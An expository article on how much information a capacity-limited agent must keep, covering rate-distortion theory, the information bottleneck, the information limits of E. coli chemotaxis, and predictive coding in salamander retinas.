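# Simplified world models: how much detail an agent with limited capacity must keep, and what it loses by discarding the rest

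## Why an agent's model must leave things out, and how to measure what is lost

A world model is whatever inside an agent lets it predict how its surroundings will change, whether or not it acts. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or an institution, and the model may be anything from a few molecules in a cell to a set of equations on a computer. Even two numbers can form a world model, though a poor one, such as a 70% chance of rain after a rainy day and an 80% chance of dry weather after a dry day. Nearly all world models are simpler than the things they describe. Researchers in several fields have tried to work out how simple a model can be before the agent starts to make errors, lose reward or waste energy as a result. Most use measures from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, which Claude Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*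 (1948).

### More situations than memory states

A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states. If the agent's surroundings have 2^m possible states, with m greater than n, the agent cannot give each of them its own memory state, and on average 2^(m−n) of them must share one. For example, a 3-bit memory has 8 states and 10-bit surroundings have 1,024, so each memory state must cover an average of 128 states of the surroundings.

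*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists the agent's being smaller than its world among the main obstacles to a theory of agents that live inside the world they act on. The usual theory of rational choice places the agent outside its environment and assumes it is large enough to hold an exact model, or even every candidate model, and rule out those that observation refutes. The paper's extreme example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent, which considers all computable environments and could not run on any computer. An agent inside its environment cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it, so every hypothesis the agent holds may be false somewhere. Adding memory does not fully solve the problem, because the memory is also part of the world. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and the agent's model of itself would have to be as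 big as the whole agent.

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth (2019) restates the difficulty in terms of maps. A map is smaller than its territory, so the mapmaker has to throw information away, but the map is useful only if it still lets a reader answer some questions reliably. A street map of New York omits potholes, water mains and street widths, but a reader can still use it to find the distance between two corners. This kind of omission is called coarse-graining, a many-to-one mapping that treats several detailed states of a system as one. For example, an engineer is coarse-graining when they read both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts on a wire as a logical zero.

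Wentworth notes that the counting argument fails if symmetry rules out most of the states that the surroundings might be in, because a small map can then be perfect. A board of a million black and white squares could be in 2^1,000,000 states, but an agent that knows it is a checkerboard needs only one bit, for the colour of the first corner. Wentworth doubts, probably rightly, that anything similar holds for the atoms in the streets of New York. Demski and Garrabrant add a subtler exception. A small agent might conceivably know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, and lack only the means to work out what follows from them. More storage for facts would not help such an agent, because its limit would be computation.

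### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Bare counting treats all states alike, though some are far more likely than others. Entropy corrects for this. It is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits, and for a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x) the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Shannon gives the example of a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, assigned in that order, give the more common letters shorter codes, so a long message averages 1.75 binary digits per letter.

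Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line conveys 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this leaves 81 bits a second of uncertainty about the input. Counting correct digits therefore overstates the information received. If the line were so noisy that the output had nothing to do with the input, half the digits would still be correct by chance, but the mutual information would be zero.

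A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between its input and output that any choice of input statistics can produce. A noiseless teletype with 32 symbols of equal length has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol. Fair random digits are the best input for the garbled line, so its capacity is the same 919 bits a second. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, and that no coding can do so above it. An agent's senses are a channel from the world to its memory, which is itself a channel from the past to the present.

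What an agent loses along the way stays lost. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as a decision depends on the world only through what the agent has perceived. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The inequality holds because, once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X. The pair (Y, Z) therefore carries exactly as much information about X as Y does, and Z alone cannot carry more than the pair. If a second line with the same 1% error rate follows Shannon's first, only about 860 bits a second get through. An agent whose memory has merged two situations cannot separate them by reasoning, but it can by observing the world again, because its conclusion then no longer depends on the world only through the old memory. Reasoning adds no information about the world, but it may well put the information the agent already has into a usable form.

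### The fewest bits for a given error

If an agent must lose something, the natural next step is to ask how little it can keep while staying within some tolerable error. Shannon's answer came in 1959. It requires a distortion measure, a number d(x, x̂) for how bad it is to have the representation x̂ when the truth is x. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the fewest bits that keep average distortion at or below D. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, define it as a minimum of mutual information,

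R(D) = min I(X;X̂),

where the minimum runs over all ways of assigning representations to truths, random ones included, whose average distortion is at most D. Minimising information may look perverse. But the distortion limit already guarantees the quality, as Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains, and any information that the representation carries beyond that is wasted expense. Shannon's theorem is that codes for long sequences can come as close to this minimum as one likes, and that no code of any complexity can go below it.

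A fair coin is the simplest case. An agent watches a long run of tosses, keeps a compressed record and later has to state each toss; the distortion D is the share it gets wrong. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the record, whatever uncertainty remains about a toss is uncertainty about whether the record is wrong there, and this cannot exceed h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1−D) log₂(1−D), the entropy of an event with probability D. The record must therefore carry at least 1 − h(D) bits per toss. Errors that fall at random, independently of what the record contains, meet this bound exactly, so for D up to one half

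R(D) = 1 − h(D).

Since h(0.11) is about 0.5, half a bit per toss allows 89% correct answers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* sets this against the obvious scheme, which is to store half the tosses exactly and guess the others. That scheme gets 25% wrong. The same comparison at other rates follows from the formula:

| Bits kept per toss | Errors when storing some tosses and guessing the rest | Fewest errors possible |
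|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Eliminating the last few errors takes a lot of memory. At the top of the table, an agent that accepts one error in about 77 tosses needs a tenth less memory than one that makes none.

Storing half a bit per toss can do much better than storing half the tosses if the agent encodes many tosses together. With blocks of only two tosses and one bit to spend, Krishnamachari shows that no scheme gets the error rate below 25%, because two stored patterns can match at most two of the four possible sequences, and each of the other two sequences then has at least one toss wrong. With three tosses, the agent can store just the side that came up more often and report that side three times. It is entirely right a quarter of the time and otherwise gets one toss in three wrong, which again averages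 25%, but at a third of a bit per toss. For seven tosses there is a set of 16 patterns, the Hamming code, such that each of the 128 possible sequences differs from one of the 16 in at most one place. Four bits are enough to name the pattern, and the error rate drops to 12.5% at 0.57 bits per toss.

The majority record is slightly unreliable about every toss, whereas the obvious scheme records some tosses perfectly and the rest not at all. On this measure of error, the majority record is better. However, the limit holds for long blocks, and for a biased coin the extra rate that a block of n tosses needs shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. An agent that has to respond to each event as it happens cannot wait for a block to fill up, so it will usually need more than the minimum rate R(D).

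### Which errors matter

All of these figures assume that every wrong toss counts the same. Suppose instead that the agent only has to report whether the number of heads in 100 tosses was even or odd. It can then answer perfectly by storing one bit, whereas an exact record of 99 of the tosses would let it do no better than guessing. We therefore can't say how much an agent must represent until we specify which errors matter and how much.

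Choosing a distortion measure can be hard. Squared error is the most common one for continuous quantities, largely because it is simple, but Cover and Thomas point out that it can be a poor measure of how different two recordings sound to a listener. Shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, even though the two versions sound nearly the same.

With squared error, the theory also gives a rule for which quantities to drop entirely. Suppose an agent has a fixed number of bits to describe several independent quantities that each follow a bell curve. The best policy, which Cover and Thomas call reverse water-filling, sets a common error level and assigns bits only to quantities whose variance exceeds it. The agent assumes the average value for the others. With variances of 4, 1 and 0.1 and 3 bits in total, the first quantity gets 2 bits, the second gets 1 and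 the third gets none. If the variances stay the same but errors in the third quantity do a hundred times the damage, the quantities get roughly 1.1, 0.1 and 1.8 bits, so the one the agent previously ignored gets the most.

Wentworth's essay lists a similar problem, which is to construct the map that discards as much as possible while still answering a given class of questions accurately. The class of questions plays the role of the distortion measure. He names statistical mechanics as the only field he knows that quantifies abstraction without needing sharp boundaries. Rate-distortion theory seems to be another, although it takes the distortion measure as given and doesn't help find the right one. One way to find it is to specify a second variable that the agent cares about and use it to determine what is relevant, as the information bottleneck method does.

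An agent's tolerance for error can matter more than the size of its world. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, analysed large environments in which the penalty for confusing any two states is drawn at random. They found that the resources needed for perception grow linearly with the complexity of the environment if an organism needs high fidelity, but do not depend on the number of environmental states if it can live with low fidelity. A plausible reason is that, at low fidelity, one signal can serve acceptably for a fixed share of all states, however many there are. Real environments have structure that random penalties lack, and Marzen and DeDeo present the work as a first step.

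For an agent that acts, distortion can be measured as lost reward. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) have the agent maximise expected reward minus λ times the mutual information between its beliefs about the environment and its actions, so a larger λ penalises information more heavily. They tested this on a choice among three slot machines whose average payoffs the agent believes to be about −1, 0 and 1, give or take 1. When λ is small, the agent plays each machine with a probability equal to its belief that the machine is the best. As λ rises, the agent stops playing the worst machine, then the middle one, until it plays only the machine it expects to pay most. At very high λ, their simulated agent drifts towards choosing at random. This cannot be optimal, because always playing the machine with the highest expected payoff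 also uses no information and earns 1 on average, against 0 for random play. The drift probably comes from the algorithm, which starts from random choice and changes little at each step when λ is large.

### Storage, speed, computation and energy

"Limited capacity" can mean several things, and R(D) covers some of them better than others. If a coin is tossed ten times a second and the agent tolerates 11% errors, it needs a channel that carries 5 bits a second. If it must also remember an hour of tosses, it needs 18,000 bits of storage. An agent that reacts to each toss and then forgets it needs the same channel but almost no storage.

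R(D) does not account for computation. The textbook way to reach the limit is to draw up a list of patterns at random and store the number of the one closest to what happened. For 100 tosses at half a bit each, the list has 2^50 entries, about a million billion. The agent would have to search the list and store it, which would take vastly more memory than the 50 bits it was trying to save. Codes with some regular structure, like the one for seven tosses, avoid the list but perform somewhat worse. Computation can also replace transmission. Shannon remarks that the digits of π have zero entropy, so nobody need transmit them, because a second machine at the far end could calculate them. Entropy does not account for whether that machine could do so in time.

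Energy is also a limit, because storing, sending and erasing bits all use it. In living things it often sets the other limits. *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient*, a 2024 paper on perception, gives the metabolic energy required as one reason organisms can rarely transmit everything their senses pick up. Its example source has four states with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.76 bits. A perceiver that can transmit fewer bits than that per observation has to use the same signal for different states.

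## A bacterium that steers on a hundredth of a bit per second

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming towards higher concentrations of chemicals such as amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Researchers can track its movements, watch the enzymes that carry its sensory signals, and calculate how much an ideal sensor in its place could learn. They can do all three with few other agents, so *E. coli* is a good case for testing how little information an agent can act on.

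### Runs and tumbles

A swimming cell alternates between runs and tumbles. In a run it moves fairly straight for about a second, at roughly 23 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. In a tumble it stops and turns to a nearly random new heading. The cell tends to tumble a little later than usual when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so runs that happen to point up the gradient last longer than runs that point down it. Over many runs the cell drifts towards higher concentrations, although it never chooses a direction.

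The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with the recent past. *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction* (Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues, 2023) describes this mechanism. Attractant molecules that bind to the cell's receptors quickly reduce the activity of an attached enzyme, the kinase CheA. A slower reaction, methylation, then modifies the receptors until the activity returns to normal after about ten seconds. The methylation level therefore stores an average of the concentration over roughly the last ten seconds, and the kinase activity reflects the difference between this average and the current concentration. The kinase activates a messenger protein that makes the motors more likely to start a tumble.

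This world model has room for little more than the rate at which the concentration is changing, so it leaves out the concentration itself. Tjalma and colleagues show that a sensor that predicts the next change should generally use the current concentration too, because an unusually high concentration makes a fall more likely. But *E. coli* can respond across background concentrations that differ by orders of magnitude, and the concentration changes very little during a single run. The current concentration therefore carries almost no information about the next change, and the cell loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

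The purpose of chemotaxis is to climb a chemical gradient, so the natural measure of performance is drift speed, the cell's average velocity up a steady gradient. A cell that did not respond to the chemical would have zero drift speed, and one that always swam straight up the gradient would drift at its full run speed.

### Information from signal to behaviour

In the preprint of *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) calculated the highest drift speed that a given amount of information allows. They applied rate-distortion theory to action, with drift speed in place of the tolerable error. They expressed the information as a rate, in bits per second, because the cell senses and responds continuously.

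Ordinary mutual information between signal and behaviour would have misled them. The signal here is the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes along the cell's path. In a steady gradient the cell's own movement produces all of it:

s = g·v_x,

where g is the steepness of the gradient and v_x is the cell's velocity up it. Consider a mutant that runs and tumbles normally but cannot sense the chemical. Each tumble changes its heading and so changes the signal. Anyone who watched the tumbles would learn something about the signal, and the mutual information would be above zero, yet the mutant could not climb at all.

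The mutual information rate is the sum of two transfer entropies, one for each direction of influence. The transfer entropy from signal to behaviour measures how much the signal's past improves a prediction of the cell's next move, in bits per second, when all the cell's earlier moves are already known. It is zero for the mutant. A cell needs this transfer entropy to climb, and Mattingly and colleagues call it the information rate.

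### The speed limit

For shallow gradients, they proved that

v_d/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · I / 12D_r).

Here v_d is the drift speed, v₀ the run speed and I the information rate in bits per second; the factor ln 2 converts bits to natural units. D_r, the rotational diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly random jostling by water molecules turns the cell during a run. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the cell's swimming habits:

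F = [(1−α)λ / ((1−α)λ + 2D_r)] · √(8D_r P/λ),

where λ is the usual number of tumbles per second of running, P is the fraction of time spent running, and α is the average cosine of the angle between the headings before and after a tumble (zero if tumbles randomise direction completely).

The square root comes from how the cell responds. Suppose it multiplies its usual tumble rate by 1 − ε, where ε is small and varies with the signal. The drift speed is proportional to the average of ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the cell's heading and the gradient, while the information rate is proportional to the average of ε². Halving ε therefore halves the speed but cuts the information rate to a quarter. For a fixed average of ε², the drift is fastest when ε is proportional to cos θ, and hence to how fast the concentration is changing at that moment. Information about earlier changes helps the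 cell climb only as a clue to the current one.

For a typical cell, Mattingly and colleagues measured D_r = 0.0441 per second and F = 0.531, which makes the limit about 0.61√I. At 0.01 bits per second, the cell can climb at up to 6% of its run speed, or nearly 5 millimetres an hour. Doubling the rate to 0.02 bits per second would add only 2.5 percentage points.

A cell would need 1 bit per run, or about 1 bit per second, to know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. By the coin-toss formula, an agent with only 0.01 bits per question can answer fair yes-or-no questions correctly at most 56% of the time. The cell can be wrong about any particular run and still make progress, because a slight tendency to prolong runs where the concentration is rising adds up, and the errors largely average out.

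### How close real cells come

Mattingly and colleagues combined three sets of measurements to find out how much information *E. coli* gets. They first tracked cells swimming in a uniform concentration of an attractant. Cells move almost the same way in a shallow gradient, so these tracks gave the statistics of the signal. They then stuck other cells to glass, so that the cells' behaviour could no longer affect the signal, and measured kinase activity with FRET, a technique in which energy passes between fluorescent labels on two proteins when the proteins are close together. They raised and lowered the concentration by 10%, ten times each, and the responses of 442 cells showed how strongly the kinases react. Recordings from 262 cells showed how much kinase activity fluctuates when the concentration is constant.

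Together these gave an information rate of 0.22 ± 0.03 bits per second multiplied by g², with g measured per millimetre. The researchers also tracked cells in real gradients, for more than 100,000 seconds of swimming at each steepness, and found that drift speed rose in proportion to g. Their fitted formulas give these values:

| Steepness g (per mm) | Information reaching the kinases (bits per second) | Highest possible drift (share of run speed) | Measured drift (share of run speed) |
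|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.035 | 11.4% | 7.6% |

The cells reach 66 ± 5% of the speed limit at every steepness g, because both their speed and the limit grow in proportion to g. A cell that used information perfectly could match their speed with about 44% of the bits. No real cell could reach 100%, because the ideal response depends on the rate of change at a single instant, and a cell needs time to collect the molecules to estimate it.

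Strictly, the limit applies to the information that reaches the motors. But signalling between the kinases and the motors can only lose information, so a limit calculated from the kinases also holds, though more loosely. The high efficiency suggests that the loss is modest. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) supports this, finding in its analysis that the motor side does not significantly limit the flow of information in weak gradients. The 66% figure combines measurements on different cells, and the FRET cells were a modified strain that could not swim, so the quoted error probably understates the real uncertainty.

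The limit also takes the cell's swimming habits as given, although they matter a good deal. F is highest when tumbles turn the cell about as fast as jostling does, but the typical cell tumbles nearly ten times as often as that. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that frequent tumbling may help in other surroundings, such as soft gels, where cells must back out of dead ends.

Two more recent papers also consider the transfer entropy from behaviour to signal. Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, studied a model with only two actions, run and tumble, and two signals, up and down. They recovered the square-root law, but the square root of the information from signal to behaviour accounted for only about 40% of the variation in performance across settings of the model. The geometric mean of the two flows accounted for about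 90%. However well a cell senses, it gains little from prolonging a run in a good direction if its heading quickly becomes random. In the model, a cell can still climb when the flow from behaviour to signal is zero, but not when the flow from signal to behaviour is zero.

More information flowing in both directions between sensing and actuation does not guarantee better navigation, either. In *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, Das and ten Wolde (2026) analysed a cell that tries to stay near a peak in concentration. If the cell reacts too strongly, it navigates poorly even though both transfer entropies are high. How well an agent does therefore depends on how it uses its information as well as how much it has.

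### Most of the available information never reaches the kinases

*E. coli* could climb faster with more information, and for decades the usual explanation for why it doesn't get more was a physical limit on sensing. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out in 1977 that attractant molecules reach a cell at random, so even a cell that counted them perfectly would misjudge the concentration slightly. They argued that bacteria measure concentration almost as accurately as this randomness allows.

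Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested this argument in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025). They estimate that at a concentration of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of the amino acid aspartate reach the receptors each second. Over a typical run, chance alone changes the count by about 0.3%. In a gradient of 0.05 per millimetre, a run straight up the gradient changes the concentration by only about 0.1%, so even a perfect counter would often mistake up for down. Over many runs, though, it would still collect far more information than the cell does. Using new FRET measurements at three aspartate concentrations, the researchers found that in very shallow gradients the kinases carry at most about 1.4% of the information available from the arriving molecules. The share rises to about a tenth at 0.4 per millimetre, mostly because the information a perfect counter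 could collect is by then levelling off. The published version, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026), reports the same hundredfold gap.

Cells vary, but by their estimate even a cell at the 95th percentile is only about five times closer to the physical limit than a typical one. Most of the loss comes from slow fluctuations in kinase activity, which are much larger than those the random arrival of molecules would cause.

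According to Mattingly and colleagues, Berg and Purcell wrongly assumed that a cell must detect the direction of the gradient within a single run. Berg and Purcell's condition requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 16/3, but simulated cells climbed a gradient where the ratio was 0.15, about 35 times lower.

*E. coli* can thus use its information efficiently while missing most of what is available. The 66% compares its speed with the best possible speed given the information its kinases encode, and the 1% compares that information with what they could have encoded. The two figures should not be multiplied, because one is a ratio of speeds and the other a ratio of information rates. The rates also differ in kind, since the 2021 rate counts information about all past signals and the later one counts only information about the current signal. By the square-root law, a cell with 1.4% of the available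 information should climb at about 12% of the speed of an ideal cell with the same swimming behavior, and the simulations agree well with the law.

### Does the noise matter?

Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, objects that a cell can waste information without steering badly. Suppose that the average length of a run is

τ = τ₀[1 + k(g + η) cos θ],

where τ₀ is the usual length, k is the strength of the response and η is an error in the perceived gradient that is as likely to be positive as negative. Some runs then last too long and others end too soon. When we average over many runs the errors cancel, and in a two-dimensional model the drift speed is v₀kg/2 however large the errors are.

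Endres contrasts this with larger cells such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which compare concentrations across their bodies and choose a direction. An error sends such a cell the wrong way, and experiments show that its accuracy does depend on the signal-to-noise ratio. Endres acknowledges that the cancellation holds only for shallow gradients and for errors that do not depend on the cell's heading.

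The argument holds k fixed, and it seems correct under that assumption. But a tumble rate can't fall below zero, so a cell has a limited range of responses, and noise uses up part of that range. A cell with a cleaner signal could respond more strongly to the gradient without its tumble rate reaching zero, and would then climb faster. Noise therefore slows the cell's climb only slightly at its present strength of response, but probably keeps the cell from adopting a stronger one. Endres objects that the simulations of ideal cells rest on the same information theory as the claim they support, and asks for independent simulations that vary each source of noise.

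How fast a cell climbs a steady gradient may also be the wrong standard, because a cell adapted to the worst case will look mediocre in any one gradient. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary by Endres (2026), cites work by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola, who argued that bacteria respond in the way that maximizes their minimum intake of attractant across different patterns of concentration.

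### What a better sensor would cost

The cell also has to build its sensor, making new proteins each time it divides. Tjalma and colleagues asked how much information about the future a cell can get with a fixed number of proteins. They compared this with the information bound, the most information about the future that a cell can get from a given amount of information about the past.

Their simplest sensor has R receptors, which bind the chemical, and X readout molecules, each of which records the state of one receptor. It can take at most R(1 + T/t) independent readings and store at most X of them, where T is the time over which it averages and t is how long a receptor takes to lose track of its earlier state. Suppose the cell can make 10,000 of these proteins in total. With no averaging, the best split is 5,000 of each, which gives 5,000 readings. If T is three times t, 2,000 receptors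 can supply 8,000 readings to 8,000 readout molecules.

When a signal's future depends only on its present value, the latest reading predicts it best, so a sensor that responds instantly can reach the information bound. Averaging includes older readings, which each predict less, but it also provides more of them. Up to a point, this increases the total information about the future, so the best sensor with limited resources falls short of the bound. The need for energy widens the gap, because the power needed to run the readout molecules grows as 1/T, where T is the response time, and an instant response would take unlimited power.

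The length of the chemotaxis system's methylation memory involves a similar trade-off. A very short memory would give the most up-to-date rate of change, but the receptors would adapt so fast that they hardly responded, and noise in the readout would drown out the signal. A longer memory gives a stronger response, but to older information. The best length is shorter when the cell uses more proteins. With about 10,000 proteins, as in *E. coli*, Tjalma and colleagues found that the real memory of ten seconds is close to the best for gradients of up to about 0.2 per millimetre. In steeper gradients it is too long, and the cell collects more information about the past but less about the future than the best sensor would.

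The resources that better sensing requires might then explain some of the hundredfold gap, though the model does not show how much. Mattingly and colleagues list this among several possibilities. Another is that the cell may have to amplify its signals to overcome noise in the motors, and the tightly packed receptors that do this may add noise. Laboratory strains may also have adapted to steep gradients, where even a poor sensor is good enough, though this fits poorly with the finding that the cell's memory suits shallow ones. The researchers propose measuring the information rates of individual cells. If even one cell came close to the physical limit, that would show the machinery is capable of it. The other cells would then be falling short because better sensing takes too many resources or because they have other functions to perform.

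## How a salamander's eye selects the information that predicts

Tjalma and colleagues judged the bacterium's sensor against a bound from the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about a second. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) as a way to decide which errors matter, a question that rate-distortion theory leaves open. Neuroscientists have since used it to test whether the eye passes on mainly information that helps predict what the animal will see next.

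### The information bottleneck

Tishby and his co-authors start from speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a sound recording and loses nothing about the words, but it is a poor record if the listener wants to know who was speaking. A good compression therefore depends on a second variable. Let X be what the agent observes, Y what it wants to know about, and T the encoding it keeps. An encoding is a rule p(t|x) that gives the probability of storing t after observing x. The best rule minimises

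I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the agent keeps about its observations, and the second rewards it for those that bear on Y. The number β is the most bits of memory the agent will use to keep one relevant bit. Since T depends on Y only through X, I(T;Y) can't exceed I(X;T), by the data-processing inequality, so each relevant bit takes at least one bit of memory. An agent with β below 1 therefore does best to store nothing. As β grows without limit, the encoding keeps every distinction that bears on Y.

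Suppose an agent sees one of four equally common kinds of sky, after which it rains 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. It could store the sky in several ways:

| What the agent stores | Bits about the sky | Bits about rain |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four skies it saw | 2 | 0.405 |
| Whether it was one of the two wetter skies | 1 | 0.390 |
| Whether it was the 90% or 20% sky, or one of the other two | 1 | 0.007 |

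In this example, one well-chosen bit is almost as good as two, but a badly chosen bit is nearly worthless. The best encoding stores nothing until β reaches 2, when it starts to separate wet skies from dry ones, unreliably at first. It separates the two wet skies from each other only when β reaches about 50.

Tishby and colleagues proved that the best encoding has the form

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D(x,t)) / Z(x),

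where p(t) is how often the agent stores t overall and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(x,t) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y|t)],

with the sum running over the values of Y. It measures, in bits, how badly the forecast based on t fits what really happens after x. If the agent stores the 90% sky together with the 80% one, its forecast for both is 85%, and the divergence for the 90% sky is only 0.016 bits. If it stores that sky with the two dry ones' usual label, whose forecast is 15%, the divergence is 2 bits. The average divergence equals the relevant information that the encoding loses.

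The solution is called self-consistent because p(t) and p(y|t) on the right-hand side depend on p(t|x). One finds it by guessing an encoding, computing its forecasts, reassigning the observations to suit those forecasts, and repeating. Tishby and colleagues proved that this procedure converges, though possibly to an encoding that is not the best.

Plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T) for every β gives a curve that no encoding can rise above. Its slope is 1/β, which falls as the agent keeps more information. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) point out in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* that a nervous system may therefore do better not to collect all the relevant information, because collecting the last of it would mean collecting too much irrelevant information as well.

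The divergence replaces the hand-chosen distortion measure of rate-distortion theory and follows from the probabilities that connect X and Y. This helps for speech, for example, where nobody knows the right distortion measure. But someone still has to choose Y and know those probabilities, and the method gives equal weight to all bits about Y. If missing a storm is much worse for an agent than missing a shower, the agent still needs a distortion measure that reflects the difference.

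### How much of the past is about the future

For an agent that has to predict, the natural choice of Y is the future. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) define predictive information as the mutual information between a process's past and its future. They argue that only predictive information can be useful to an organism, because acting takes time, so what an animal has seen can guide it only if it is relevant to conditions when the animal acts. But an animal may have no use for much of what it could predict.

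Let S(N) be the entropy of N successive observations. The information that N observations give about the next M is then

S(N) + S(M) − S(N+M).

For a long record, S(N) grows roughly in proportion to N. Any part exactly proportional to N cancels out of this formula, so predictive information must grow more slowly than the record, and its share of what the agent has observed falls towards zero.

Bialek and colleagues found three ways in which predictive information can grow with N. It can stay bounded, either because the process repeats itself, so that an agent that knows the current point in the cycle has nothing more to learn, or because the future depends only on the present state. In the weather model with a 70% chance of rain after a rainy day and an 80% chance of dry weather after a dry one, a hundred days contain about 79 bits. If the agent already knows the two percentages, only 0.19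 bits help it predict the future, and all of that information is in the last day's weather.

If the agent has to learn the percentages from the record, predictive information grows logarithmically. With K unknown parameters it approaches

(K/2) log₂ N

bits, apart from a constant. The typical error in each estimate shrinks as 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the error and adds about one binary digit to each parameter. For the two weather percentages, each doubling of the record adds about one bit.

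Growth as a power of N, such as √N, indicates that no fixed list of parameters is enough. This happens when an agent learns a smooth probability curve of unknown shape. More data lets it divide the range into finer bins, and the number of bins it can usefully fill grows as √N. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, a shorter paper by the same group, gives English text as another example, based partly on Shannon's experiments with human readers. The type of growth therefore shows whether an agent can finish learning a process or will keep finding more structure the longer it watches.

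### A bar with inertia and random kicks

The retina is the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Its output cells, the ganglion cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes to the brain, which gets all its visual information from them. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, placed retinas from larval tiger salamanders on a grid of 252 electrodes and recorded 53 ganglion cells at once. They showed the retina a dark bar whose position x and velocity v changed from one frame to the next according to

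x_next = x + vΔ

v_next = (1 − ΓΔ)v − ω²xΔ + ξ√(DΔ).

Δ is one frame, or 1/60 of a second. Γ is 20 per second, so friction removes a third of the bar's velocity each frame. The term with ω pulls the bar back to the centre like a spring, ξ is a random kick, and D sets the strength of the kicks. The bar's motion is therefore predictable only for a short time.

The bar's current position and velocity contain everything the past can reveal about its future. Knowing both exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a real observer can only narrow them down to an ellipse of possible values. The number of bits fixes the area of the ellipse, but the observer can make the ellipse narrow in position or narrow in velocity. Palmer and colleagues compared two ellipses that each use 0.42 bits of information about the past. The one narrower in position gives 0.40 bits about the next frame, and the one narrower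 in velocity gives only 0.18. This is plausibly because the bar moves very little in a sixtieth of a second, so a position estimate stays accurate, whereas friction and a new kick quickly make a velocity estimate out of date.

To measure what the cells convey about the future, the researchers had to show the same future many times after different pasts. They generated a path of 10 million frames and searched it for stretches whose last two positions, and therefore final velocities, were the same. They joined these stretches to a common continuation. This gave thirty futures with one hundred pasts each. Each past and each future lasted about 0.8 seconds. If cells respond in a characteristic way just before a particular future, whichever past preceded it, their response carries information about that future. Within one frame a cell almost always fires once or not at all, so five cells have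 32 possible responses.

### What the error bar allows

One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits of information about the past. Under the bottleneck curve, a group with that much information about the past can carry at most 0.097 bits about the future, and this group's measured share of that maximum was 0.98 ± 0.39.

One error bar either side of the estimate gives a range of 0.59 to 1.37. Values above 1 are impossible, so the result is compatible with anything from about 60% of the maximum to all of it. Two error bars below the estimate is 0.20. The ellipse that favoured velocity captured at most 45% of what was possible with its bits, which is only 1.4 error bars below the estimate. The result for this group alone therefore can't firmly exclude a code that uses its bits inefficiently.

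Palmer and colleagues also found that the group's predictive information fell as the theoretical limit does, within the errors, when they looked further ahead. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group close to the limit. But they searched for these groups, and other groups containing the same cells were not close. Each cell belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, and with errors this large, the best of even a few dozen would probably look nearly optimal by luck. The researchers reply that there is no reason to expect a random group of cells to be efficient, because only the groups that the brain reads together matter. That is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the brain reads these groups.

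A comparison with simulated cells makes luck a less likely explanation. Salisbury and Palmer (2015), in *Optimal prediction and natural scene statistics in the retina*, fitted ganglion cells with a standard model in which each cell adds up the recent light with fixed weights and fires at a rate that depends on the total. No group of five model cells carried as much information about the future as the best real groups. The model cells came close to a looser bound, which applies to an observer whose information is 117 milliseconds old. Real salamander ganglion cells take at least 50 milliseconds to respond fully to a flash, yet the best groups performed as though they had almost no delay.

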